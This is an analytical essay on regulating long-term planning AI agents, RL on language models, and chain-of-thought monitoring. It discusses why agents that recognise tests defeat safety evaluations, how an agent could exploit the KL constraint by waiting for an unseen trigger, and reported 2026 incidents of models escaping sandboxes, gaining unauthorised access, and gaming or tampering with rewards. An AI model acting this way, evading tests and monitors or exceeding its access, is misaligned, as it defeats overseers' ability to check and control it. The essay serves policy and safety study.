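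He called computing power a crude measure and didn't commit to a number. He said the threshold might be 10 to the twenty-something operations, or maybe 10 to the thirty-something. The exponent matters a great deal. A common rule of thumb estimates a language model's training compute as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that gives about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. A threshold of 10²⁵ would cover this 2024 model, while one of 10³⁰ would exempt even a model trained with 25,000 times as much compute.

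Cohen and colleagues propose enforcing the ban through mandatory reporting, controls on production, and strict limits on access to the resources that such an agent requires. A government worried about developers abroad could restrict hardware exports or sign treaties that let each side verify the other's compliance. Cohen would exempt systems that purely imitate people, because even very good imitators shouldn't pick actions much better than a person would. He accepts that the ban would also stop some harmless agents. Better research could reduce their number, but he doubts that anyone will manage to define the dangerous agents very precisely, and he doesn't think we can wait for that.

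### Why not just test them?

For capable LTPAs, the *Science* article rejects the usual way to regulate a dangerous product, which is to test it and license the versions that pass. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from Cohen's research centre at Berkeley, describes the difficulty as finding out, without giving a system the chance to bypass human control, whether it would.

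Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new agent would seize the company's computers if it could. If the developer gives it a real chance, a dangerous agent will seize them, and the test will cause a disaster. The developer could instead build a replica of the company's network with a tempting gap in its defences. A dangerous agent that mistakes the replica for the real network will attack it, and the developer can shut the agent down. But a dangerous agent that recognises the replica gains nothing by attacking it, and the developer will release it into the real world if it behaves well. A safe agent would also behave well, so the developer can't tell the two apart.

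In terms of probabilities,

P(dangerous | pass) / P(safe | pass) = [P(pass | dangerous) / P(pass | safe)] × prior odds.

Suppose a developer thinks an agent is 50% likely to be dangerous. A safe agent always passes the test, and a dangerous one fails only when the replica fools it. If the replica fools a dangerous agent nine times out of ten, a pass reduces the probability of danger to about 9%. If the replica never fools it, the probability stays at 50% however many times the agent passes.

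The argument depends on a dangerous agent holding back during the test, which makes sense only if the agent cares about what happens afterwards. An agent that cares only about reward within the present session has no reason to give up any of it to be released. I think this is the best reason for drawing the line at long-term planning. Cohen has designed a short-sighted agent of this kind, which he calls Boxed Myopic AI. It works with a person in a sealed room, and pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode. The agent therefore has no reward at stake by the time its actions can affect the outside world. Cohen grants that this much isolation would be inconvenient for some business uses.

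It also assumes that developers can tell a safe test from a real opportunity. That assumption failed in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* recounts. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* lists similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta. These cases support the claim that testing itself can be dangerous, but they also show that tests of current models can reveal bad behaviour. This is compatible with Cohen's argument, which concerns good results. A passed test is weaker evidence of safety the better the agent is at spotting tests, but a failed test is worth taking seriously at any level of capability.

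The weakest step is the assumption that a capable agent will know when it is in a test. Cohen says that tricking agents will work for a while and then stop working. But an agent that can't be sure takes a risk whenever it acts. Let q be the probability it gives to an opportunity being real, G what it would gain from a real takeover and L what it would lose if it attacked a fake and its developers noticed. It should attack only if

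q × G > (1 − q) × L.

If developers stage a hundred convincing fakes for every real opportunity, the chance that any given opportunity is real is about 1%. The agent should then hold back unless it would gain around a hundred times more from a real opportunity than it would lose by being caught in a fake one. This deterrence could keep a dangerous agent harmless without revealing that it was dangerous, but it would fail as soon as the agent found one reliable sign that it was in the real world. Osogami describes agents that behave well until a set date, or that wait until their supervisors aren't paying attention. A tester can easily fake a clock, but five years of news and a million customers would be harder to fake. Deterrence may also fail if the agent values permanent control highly enough to gamble on a 1% chance.

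Osogami compares such agents to products that behave differently during inspection, and cites the Volkswagen scandal. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Engineers exposed this by measuring the exhaust on the open road. A developer can't safely run the equivalent of a road test on an agent that might take over, because the test could give it the chance to do so. This is also a problem for *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025), which proposes measuring an AI system's degree of agency before release and compares the tests to crash tests for cars. Unlike a car, a planning agent may behave differently when it is being tested.

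The argument covers only tests of behaviour. It doesn't rule out proving an agent safe mathematically, or learning to read its goals from its internal workings.

### Do weaker agents tell us anything?

Cohen thinks that findings from agents too weak to take over mostly won't extrapolate to stronger ones. He says researchers could publish hundreds of papers over several years showing that some trick works on the best agents of the day, and the whole field would still be irrelevant to agents that see through the trick.

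That seems too strong. Work on weaker agents could show which training methods produce systems that cheat when they think nobody is looking. It could also show how quickly models are getting better at recognising tests, which would at least help developers judge when to stop trusting the results. But Cohen is right about the extrapolation. A parent who has caught a four-year-old in every lie has not learned how honest the child will be at sixteen, when the child may be better at lying. Once an agent can recognise the test, a perfect score could mean that it behaves well in general or only that it behaves well when tested, and scores from agents that couldn't recognise the test don't help to determine which.

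### Three lines and one coding agent

A hypothetical coding agent is useful for comparing different ways of drawing the line. Its developer first trained a language model to imitate human text, then rewarded it whenever its programs passed software tests. A company asks the agent to speed up the program that handles customer payments. It reads files, runs commands and edits code by itself for 125 hours, from six on Friday evening until eleven on Wednesday night. MINT Research's *Model Capabilities and Open-Model Markets* (2026) cites a report of a research demonstration of the same length by Qwen 3.8 Max, which it describes as Alibaba's model for long-running agent work.

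| Line drawn by | Is this agent forbidden? | Who can tell, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Training method | Yes, if the line covers RL on text | The developer, before training |
| Planning horizon | Unclear | Possibly nobody |
| Length of autonomous action | Depends on what counts as an action | Whoever runs it, during the run |

A rule based on training method is easy to apply, because developers know whether they used reward. But it would also cover a chatbot that had received a little RL to make it more polite. In the 2024 interview, Cohen called the chatbots of the time technically reinforcement learners but "not very strong ones", because most of their ability came from imitating text. The share that comes from reward may well have grown since then. The rule also misses planners that never received a reward. For example, an engineer could have a model trained purely by imitation propose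 a thousand plans, then use a second program to search for the one that best serves some distant goal. The combined system would fit the definition of an LTPA.

An agent's planning horizon is the property closest to what makes it dangerous, and the hardest to observe. One way to measure it is by how training treats delayed rewards. Many RL methods multiply a reward that arrives n steps later by γⁿ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its value, and one 1,000 steps away keeps almost none. A regulator could cap γ or limit how long each training task lasts.

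Suppose the coding agent was trained on two-hour tasks and a customer watches it work for five days. The developer would report a two-hour horizon. The agent may be planning five days ahead or doing one two-hour job after another, and the training records don't show which. Tillman (2026) notes that some models keep improving when people let them use far more computation on a task than they used in training, so the training horizon may understate what a model can do later. Even if the horizon is measured, the definition doesn't specify how long counts as "long". The *Science* proposal would forbid the coding agent only if it were also sufficiently capable, and nobody has set a threshold for that.

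Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take before it has to consult a person. He objects to thresholds for training compute mainly because recent agents get much of their ability from computation they do while working. Limiting that computation wouldn't work well either, since agents can store the results of one run and use them in the next, and several people can run copies of the same agent in parallel. He would let agents take T actions in a row once there was enough evidence that every sequence of T − 1 actions carried very low risk. Developers would file a description of the permitted actions, the proposed limit and the safety evidence for shorter sequences, and a regulator would decide.

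In its 125 hours, the coding agent might produce 30 million tokens of text, run 20,000 commands and change the live payment system 12 times. It would exceed a limit of 1,000 actions if each token or each command counts as an action, but not if only changes to the live system count. Osogami leans towards counting actions with tangible effects outside the agent. Developers would propose their own way of counting, so a developer who wants to sell the agent will presumably propose counting only changes to the live system. The customer could also split the job among forty agents. Osogami would then count their actions together, but he admits he has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance.

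The step from T − 1 to T has a more basic weakness. Suppose a takeover requires 5,000 actions. An agent that plans one but is limited to 4,999 actions will behave perfectly, and its record will then justify raising the limit to 5,000. The testing problem therefore remains even though the agent is working in the real world. Osogami presents the rule as a baseline that doesn't fully solve the problem but is meant to slow the growth of autonomy, which it would do. If the coding agent had to stop every five hours for a half-hour review, the 24 pauses would lengthen its job from 125 hours to 137, provided a reviewer was always available.

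Osogami's rule is for operators, since a researcher can build any agent and would break the rule only by leaving it running too long. Researchers have to apply a taboo before they start work, so training method is the most practical of the three places to draw the line, even though it is less closely tied than planning horizon to what makes an LTPA dangerous.

### Breaking a rule without knowing it

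Some proposals to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI) avoid technical definitions and forbid whatever would lead to catastrophe. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)* objects that such a rule can't apply until the harm has happened. If the law bans "AI that causes human extinction", a developer can't know beforehand whether a project violates it, and nobody would be left to enforce it afterwards.

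The post responds to *What could a policy banning AGI look like*, which questions whether defining AGI loosely is much of a problem. Courts do manage with vague terms. The lawyer replies that the stakes are lower in ordinary cases, since society survives when a court confuses murder with manslaughter, and that companies make a practice of exploiting vague terms. Multinationals arrange their taxes to stop just short of evasion and get away with perhaps 80% of what the law was meant to prevent. An AGI ban that companies could avoid to that extent would be useless.

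The lawyer models the proposal on nuclear control, which sets thresholds for ingredients, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. For AI, the post suggests thresholds for abilities such as replicating autonomously, acquiring resources or deceiving people systematically. Developers who crossed them would be liable even if they meant no harm. The post dismisses limits on computing power as crude proxies that companies would game.

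I think the objection to prohibiting outcomes is right, but I doubt the proposed remedy. Plutonium can be weighed, whereas an agent capable of systematic deception might hide that ability from an evaluator, and the developer again wouldn't know whether the rule applies. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) distinguishes prohibitions on capabilities, uses and outcomes, and notes that capability prohibitions imply evaluating systems in advance. If the testing argument is correct, that evaluation is unreliable for the systems that matter most. A limit on computing power is blunt, but an agent can't distort the measurement by behaving differently when tested.

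The *Science* proposal is partly open to the lawyer's objection, because "capable of thwarting human control" describes an agent by what it could bring about. The proposal also relies on training resources, which would let developers know whether it covers their systems once someone sets a threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* addresses the same uncertainty with a broader ban. Its Article I also prohibits activities that materially advance towards superintelligence, since nobody knows when further progress would produce it.

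### What a law adds to a taboo

Disapproval does little to deter a company that expects to make billions from an agent. A law can take the money away, and it can apply before anyone builds the system. Sanders and Casar's bill to ban superintelligence would require government authorisation to develop advanced models. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, officials could inspect those models and order developers to disconnect them from the internet, and companies could forfeit intellectual property and other assets connected with a violation. The Standard reports that some offenders could also face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. States can also control hardware, which disapproving colleagues cannot. The draft treaty would deny non-member countries any AI chips that could lead to superintelligence without supervision.

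A law applies only within its jurisdiction, though, and *From Slaves to Synths* (2026) warns that a prohibition may drive the work underground or offshore. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen gave deliberately optimistic odds that governments would outlaw dangerous agents: 60% for the United States, 75% for China, and 90% for the European Union. He gave 30% odds that every wealthy, livable jurisdiction would do so. Researchers who hold a taboo can in principle carry it across borders, and no parliament has to approve it.

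Companies can also work around the wording of a law. If it caps autonomous runs at 1,000 actions, a lawyer can advise a client to comply by splitting the job among forty agents. Colleagues who share a taboo on long-term planners can recognize the workaround and think less of whoever set it up. But they can do so only if they agree on what they object to, and Cohen found little sign of that among academics in 2024. He said that most of those who didn't agree with him either declined to speculate or said they were more concerned about something else, without explaining why his concern was mistaken. A university listing of Cohen and colleagues' article shows 32 citations in the Scopus database, which is not many for a *Science* paper co-written by two of the best-known researchers in AI.

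### Late 2026

No government appears to have adopted the *Science* proposal. The American bill is the closest measure in Congress, but press reports describe limits based on computing power and capability and don't mention planning horizons. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the bill would permanently ban AI that outperforms people and any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also impose a temporary pause on training, modifying or fine-tuning any model above a computing threshold. If the coding agent's model is above that threshold, the pause would stop further work on the model whether the agent plans for two hours or five days. The *Science* proposal would not restrict large models unless they were long-term planners.

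The bill to ban AI superintelligence was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Landes writes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, and Representative Yassamin Ansari wants the ban at the top of their agenda. But the new majority wouldn't be enough if President Trump vetoed the bill, and his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models.

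There are signs of disapproval inside the industry. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, both endorsed the bill while employed there. Neither company has stopped building advanced AI as a result. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* observed in 2025 that much research was going into longer planning horizons, and Alibaba's 125-hour demonstration suggests that this research has succeeded. A developer who abandoned long-running agents now would be giving up a product that competitors already offer.

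## Reinforcement learning that makes language models more capable

An early proposal for a norm about language models concerned their size. Its author argued in an online post that researchers should frown upon groups that massively scale AI systems with little regard for safety. Disapproval looked easy because changing a research culture takes less effort than doing research or lobbying a government, and researchers in a small field can change their minds faster than a legislature can pass a law.

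One commenter objected that the people who needed persuading were the users of large models, not researchers. Google, Meta and OpenAI were buying processors by the tens of thousands because customers wanted what large models could do. To reduce that demand, in this view, a taboo would have to apply to everyone who uses a large model and asks for a better one.

A defender of the proposal conceded that disapproval can't cancel out the influence of money but thought it could slow AI development. If 10% of researchers refused to work on very large models, companies would have fewer people to build them. The defender guessed that a refusal by about 20% of researchers at the major companies might delay advanced AI by five years, but called this a wild guess.

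That guess looks optimistic. Suppose progress is proportional to the number of researchers and nobody replaces those who leave. If a fraction f refuses, work that would have taken T years takes T/(1 − f) years. A refusal by 20% of researchers then causes a five-year delay only if the work would otherwise have taken twenty years. If it would have taken five, half of all researchers would have to refuse to cause the same delay. The delay is longer if the refusers are unusually productive, and shorter once companies hire replacements. Another commenter expected that if Google closed its AI laboratories, Meta would make up for the lost work, and after Meta, OpenAI or a Chinese firm such as Baidu.

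### Prediction is fine, problem-solving is not

A norm against a training method faces the same pressure from customers. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, a post from December 2024, appeared three months after OpenAI reported using RL to train o1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The post does not object to large models as such, and it accepts what it calls pure language modelling, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. It also accepts RL from human feedback (RLHF), in which training favours the answers that people rate highly, as long as this makes a model more helpful without making it much more capable. It likewise accepts software that calls the same model many times, for instance to reason in steps or search the web.

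The author rejects "open-ended RL", which rewards the underlying model for solving difficult problems so that it gets better at solving them. The objection is based on how language modelling and RL assign credit to each token in, for example, a 5,000-token proof. Language modelling is a form of imitation, so it scores each token only by whether it came next in the text. In the simplest kind of RL, a reward R arrives after the last token and multiplies the adjustment for every token, including the first. RL therefore makes an odd-looking opening step more likely if it leads to a correct answer 5,000 tokens later. The author describes this as training models to plan ahead.

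This raises several worries. Reward can keep pushing a model beyond the human level, whereas training it to mimic human text puts little pressure on it to exceed that level. A model that plans might lie to achieve a goal, which a pure predictor has no reason to do. And a model rewarded for its final answers need not write down the reasoning that produced them.

A machine-learning researcher asked in the comments why RLHF should be any different, since it also rewards whole answers and so applies the same reward, R, to every token. The author replied that RLHF mostly gets a model to use knowledge it already has, and that planning helps little in writing a passage that a reader will like. That is plausible, but it makes the taboo depend on a method's effect instead of the method itself, and a developer may not know the effect until training is over.

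A more precise rule would forbid rewards that come from checking whether an answer is correct. Developers would know in advance whether they were breaking it. It would still leave a large loophole, because a company could train one model on such rewards and then train a second to predict the first one's solutions. The second model would have many of the abilities the rule was meant to prevent, even though it was a pure language model that had never received a reward.

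### A small model that shows its work

The same researcher defended RL on safety grounds, using a hypothetical example. Two models, one large and one small, must solve sums such as 6 + 2 modulo 5, which is 3. The large model learns to give the answer straight away. The small one can't, so its developers reward it for writing out steps that lead to the right answer, and it eventually does as well as the large one. People can read the small model's steps, but not the large model's internal calculation. They also have some reason to believe that the small model relies on its steps, since it failed without them, and they can test this by changing a step and seeing whether the answer gets worse.

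The post's author objected that this comparison assumes both models reach the same level of ability, and thought the first priority should be to stay below a dangerous level. If pure language models make for weaker systems, the author counts that as an advantage. Developers can also get a model to reason in steps without RL by asking it to.

The researcher doubted that prompting models to reason would be enough to change what companies build. Step-by-step prompting helped GPT-3.5 but did not discourage the development of GPT-4. But the researcher thought that using RL to train a model to reason well might make the next giant model less worth building.

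The disagreement is over what companies would do under a taboo. The taboo would delay more capable systems if companies settled for weaker ones. But if they made up the difference with much larger models, those models would be just as capable and harder to read, with most of the same benefits and dangers.

Another commenter thought the chance of humanity stopping at pure language models was roughly zero. The commenter argued that rewarding a system for correct answers and for following instructions sounds about as safe as AI training could be, so legislators would need a much better argument before they banned it. The author granted that rewarding a system for solving maths problems is less dangerous than rewarding it for getting things done in the real world, but expected real-world rewards to become commonplace soon.

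### The leash

Developers who use RL on language models commonly apply the KL constraint that some roboticists favour, which is meant to keep the model close to a trusted policy, in this case a text predictor. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, published in 2025 by Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Bengio and Russell, explains why this constraint might fail.

Suppose a trusted employee would never delete her company's backups. A predictor trained on too few records of her work to rule this out gives deletion a probability of one in a thousand. An agent that deletes the backups with the same probability has a KL divergence of zero from the predictor, but its divergence from the employee is infinite because she would never do it. Developers want to limit the divergence from the employee, but they can only measure the divergence from the predictor.

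An agent can exploit this gap deliberately. Take the hypothesis that the employee always follows the security manual. A careful predictor also has to consider a variant, in which she follows the manual until some event E happens for the first time and from then on does whatever earns the agent the most reward. As long as E has never happened, the records fit both hypotheses equally well, and the variant suffers only for being more complicated. If it takes Δ more bits to write as a computer program, the predictor gives it at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original. An agent that waits for E and then pursues reward single-mindedly therefore incurs a divergence of at most about Δ bits, where

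Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d.

K is the length of the shortest program that describes something. U is the agent's goal, v is the level of reward it aims for, ξ is the probability the predictor assigned to everything that has happened so far, and d is a small constant. If Δ is 20, the agent uses 20 bits once and can then continue indefinitely.

More training data barely helps because, although it makes unprecedented events rarer, the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering road conditions missing from enormous datasets.

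The theorem concerns an ideal predictor that no computer could run, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a real model, Mixtral-8x7B. They had it play a student in a conversation and trained an agent to play the teacher. After each of the student's replies, a separate program scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens. The researchers limited how far the teacher could depart from what Mixtral would have written to either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. Ten nats is enough for the teacher to always write something that Mixtral would have had a one-in-22,000 chance of writing.

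The teachers learned to send empty messages, which tended to draw empty replies. The program scored an empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5, and short turns left room for more of them. Starting the silence used much of the budget, but continuing it used almost none. The teachers with 20 nats also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns. It seems unlikely that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps responding with silence, so the agent had probably moved much further from real teachers than from the model that imitated them.

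GPT-3.5 picked the original Mixtral teacher's transcript over the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons and over the 10-nat agent's in 85%. Silence was no less frequent in longer conversations with the same budget.

The experiment had only seven training runs, and Cohen and colleagues discarded one because its agent had learned to earn too little reward. The behaviour they observed, a teacher sulking, is also far from catastrophic. The experiment shows that an agent can use a modest budget to lock in a simple behaviour that people would rarely show. But the argument also requires that the strategies that earn an advanced agent the most reward are simple, which the experiment doesn't show.

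Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious predictor. It gives each action the lowest probability the action has under any plausible hypothesis about the person. With the remaining probability, the agent stops and asks for help. If there is no chance that the employee would delete the backups under one plausible hypothesis, the agent can't delete them either. As a result, the agent sometimes interrupts people and may never reach the best possible performance. When the paper appeared, nobody knew how to compute such a predictor efficiently.

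RLHF usually relies on the same constraint, so the result also casts doubt on the safety of the training that *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* would allow. Still, the danger arises only when an agent is good enough at finding high-reward strategies, and companies use RL aimed at capability to make agents better at that.

### Scientist AI

Researchers who give up RL need something else to build. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, with Bengio as lead author, proposes Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. One part would generate theories that might explain the data, and another would answer questions by weighing those theories. A biologist might ask whether a drug lowers blood pressure and receive a probability with the reasons for it. The biologist could also use the same probabilities to choose the experiment that would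 best distinguish between the theories, without needing an agent to plan the research.

Bengio and his co-authors don't think it would be safe to stop at pure language modelling. A model that imitates people may pick up their self-interest and dishonesty, and running many copies at once could make it more capable than any person. They would therefore train Scientist AI to explain why people write what they do, instead of writing like them. They also worry about predictions that affect the world, such as an election forecast that sways voters. They propose asking the system what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no influence.

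It is hard to estimate how much computing power Scientist AI would need. Finding the exact probabilities could take a very large amount. A developer could approximate them with less, but the plan's firmest safety guarantees hold only in the limit as computing power grows. Scientist AI is also easy to misuse. Somebody could ask it how to achieve a goal, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. A short program that carried out the answers and reported the results would turn the system into an agent. A community that adopted Scientist AI would still need a norm, or something stronger, against doing this.

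People may also be unwilling to settle for advice. A commenter on *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* wrote that people want a system that does their work rather than one that tells them what to do. A programmer, for example, would rather have a bug fixed than explained. Bengio and his co-authors cite an estimate that human-level AI would be worth around 10 quadrillion dollars. If advice supplied 90% of that value, companies would still have a quadrillion-dollar incentive to build agents.

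Scientist AI could instead act as a guardrail, estimating the chance that an agent's next action would cause harm and blocking the action if the chance was too high. This would suit the programmer, who could keep the agent, but Scientist AI would no longer be a substitute for agents. It might even weaken a taboo on building agents by making them safer to use. Bengio and his co-authors offer the guardrail as a pragmatic option in case society goes ahead with agents anyway. They believe only global coordination can end the race to build agents, and hope that a safe way to get many of the benefits would make countries more willing to agree.

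### What companies did instead

Companies adopted open-ended RL on a large scale, as *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) describes. Between GPT-1 and GPT-4, OpenAI made much of its progress by increasing the amount of next-token training a million times. Leading companies then put much more of their effort into RL on models that had already learned to predict text, which produced o1, o3 and GPT-5. The shift partly supports the researcher who thought that RL would draw effort away from ever larger language models, although it doesn't show what companies would have done under a taboo.

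Companies chose RL although it teaches a model little per token. Late in next-token training, each token supplies perhaps 3 bits of information. In RL on a task that a model either passes or fails, a whole attempt supplies at most 1 bit. An attempt of 10,000 tokens therefore supplies at most 0.0001 bits per token, and some tasks take a million tokens. The essay suggests that RL makes up for this by teaching narrow skills in great depth, including hard mathematics and software engineering. A company that stopped using RL would give up abilities that it had chosen for extra training and that next-token prediction had not taught as well.

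### The pauses of August and September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic reported three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. Fortune (2026) reports that both companies said their RL environments, the tasks and grading software used to train models, were a source of the problem.

OpenAI announced its first pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and gave an update in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic described its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement on the restart.

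| Company and date of statement | What it stopped | What resumed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 18 August and 1 September | RL training on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks; its largest planned RL run, for longer | Smaller runs first, then the largest on 28 August; some small experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September |
| Anthropic, 31 August | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models, for several weeks | Most RL; some environments still needed a manual review or a better monitor |
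| OpenAI, October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, for 11 days | RL training and internal use, on 1 October |

Neither company gave up RL, even briefly. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that OpenAI kept working on customer-facing products throughout the August pause. The commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems* observes that both companies paused only the parts of their work they couldn't trust, until they had precautions in place. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that after the September pause, OpenAI barred internet access for frontier-model training.

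OpenAI said that the stricter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. It estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored. A company can run this monitoring and still sell the resulting agents, but if it gave up RL that makes models more capable, it would lose much of what makes the agents worth buying.

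Anthropic also deliberately trained a model on 80 of its own RL environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. It behaved worse than it had before this training, and worse than several of Anthropic's public models. This supports the warning that reward can teach a model to do harm in pursuit of a task. But the experiment used environments chosen for their flaws, so it supports a norm against careless RL more than a norm against RL in general. OpenAI credits more careful grading during RL with helping to make Astra, the model it was preparing for release, its best-behaved so far.

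### Norm or accident response?

There are some signs of a norm. In February, well before the July incidents, Anthropic threw away three days of RL training on a model called Mythos Preview because the model had begun to game its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its RL environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of those it was using. OpenAI slowed down in August partly because of the break-in and partly because of early evidence that Astra, which had played no part in it, might be dangerously good at hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a leading AI company committed to slowing work on one of its own models over such concerns. In its account of the break-in, OpenAI wrote of "pacing capabilities when needed".

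OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in prompted Anthropic to investigate, and it found incidents of its own. Within weeks, both companies had built monitors that can stop a model during training.

Most of the evidence, however, fits a simpler explanation, that the companies paused to fix their own problems. Anthropic's freeze in April was for quality control, because its staff were producing environments faster than they could check them. The August and September pauses followed embarrassing failures and ended once the companies were satisfied with their own repairs. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the government about the delay to Astra. No company said that it stopped because colleagues, customers or rivals would have punished it for carrying on. Axios also reports that in February Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause training if its models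 became too capable for it to control. It paused some training that summer anyway, which suggests that the incidents mattered more than the promise.

If a norm is forming, it is against running RL on powerful models without secure environments and working monitors. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* argued that companies should not run capability-raising RL at all. Better evidence of even the weaker norm would be a company that stopped a profitable run, without having suffered an incident, because its peers considered the safeguards inadequate. Anthropic doesn't appear to expect disapproval to stop such runs across the industry. It has called for a lawful and verifiable way for companies to slow down together, and says this will require coordination between government and industry.

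## Training on a model's written reasoning

Some developers that use RL to make language models more capable say they reward a model for its answers and actions, but not for what it writes in its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before it answers. The reason for this restriction is that rewarding or penalizing the reasoning can make it a worse guide to what the model is doing.

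### The rule and its edges

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, named the forbidden practice in *The Most Forbidden Technique* in March 2025. In his description, a model produces an output X by a method M, and a developer inspects M with a technique T. His rule is to train only on X, never on M or T. T could be a program that reads the chain of thought, or a tool that searches the network's internal numbers for signs of deception. The narrow form of the norm protects only the chain of thought, while the wider form forbids training against any tool used to inspect a model.

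Suppose a model receives a task q, writes reasoning z and produces an answer y. The narrow rule allows a reward R(q, y) and forbids a reward R(q, z, y). Training on the permitted reward still changes the reasoning, since it makes whatever steps led to a good answer more likely. But two attempts at the same task with the same answer must receive the same reward, even if their reasoning differs. If a coding model writes that it will fake a test result and then does so, its developer may penalise the fake if the developer detects it without relying on the reasoning. The developer may also use the reasoning to decide to block the program, but not to lower the reward.

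An engineer can test for compliance by checking whether the reward depends on the chain of thought. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, suggests taking finished attempts, altering only the chain of thought, and seeing whether the reward changes by more than random variation would explain.

Indirect influence is harder to rule out. If a monitor finds a cheat in the chain of thought and an engineer then fixes the training task that allowed it, the monitor's discovery has affected how the next model learns, even though no grader has read the reasoning. Mowshowitz counts this as pressure too, and admits that avoiding it is very hard. Applied strictly, his version of the norm would let a company read a model's reasoning but hardly ever act on it, which defeats much of the purpose of reading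 it. A workable norm probably has to be limited to direct rewards and penalties.

A rule about rewards also doesn't cover training by imitation. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI sometimes trains models to imitate the outputs of earlier ones, so a new model may inherit flaws in an old model's reasoning. A "train only on X" rule would cover this if the copied text included the reasoning.

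### What the developers agreed to

The idea predates its name, since Mowshowitz quotes a 2022 warning by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, against optimising a model to satisfy a detector of bad thoughts. In March 2025, OpenAI published experiments on the practice and recommended against "applying strong optimization pressure directly to the CoTs of frontier reasoning models". The words "strong", "directly" and "frontier" each leave room for exceptions. OpenAI also presented this advice as temporary, until researchers understood such pressure better, which makes it closer to a moratorium than a taboo.

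Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI safety, welcomed the recommendation and said Anthropic had described the same policy as its own. But Anthropic's commitment seems to have been less firm than this suggests, because the company exposed the reasoning of its Claude Opus 4 model to grading. Redwood Research attributes this to unclear priorities about whether to avoid such exposure.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) recommends that developers measure how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning, publish the results, and take them into account when deciding what to train or release. This is milder than a ban on grading the reasoning, which the paper does not ask for. It is a position paper with about forty authors, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, who wrote as individuals rather than on behalf of their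 employers. They think a developer might be justified in grading the reasoning if this greatly improved a model's behaviour and made it only slightly harder to monitor. They also warn that a firm commitment to preserve the chain of thought as it is could rule out better safety methods.

Companies have acted on the request for measurements. OpenAI added monitoring results to the system cards (published safety documents) of several existing models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking, and released test data and code so that other developers could run the tests too. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that developers publish such tests as a norm. In Europe, according to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), signatories of a code of practice for general-purpose AI must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time it reaches the market. The report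 must include evaluations and five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can check this material, but the samples would not reveal whether a grader had read the model's reasoning during training.

### Disclosed breaches

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have broken the narrow rule. The table lists the cases for which Redwood Research's two reviews report the share of training affected.

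| Model | What went wrong | Share affected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | A technical error exposed the reasoning, mostly near the end of training | Under 0.01% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | A separate technical error, which Anthropic missed for a long time | About 8% of training episodes |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | Some automated graders could read the reasoning | 1.5% of attempts |

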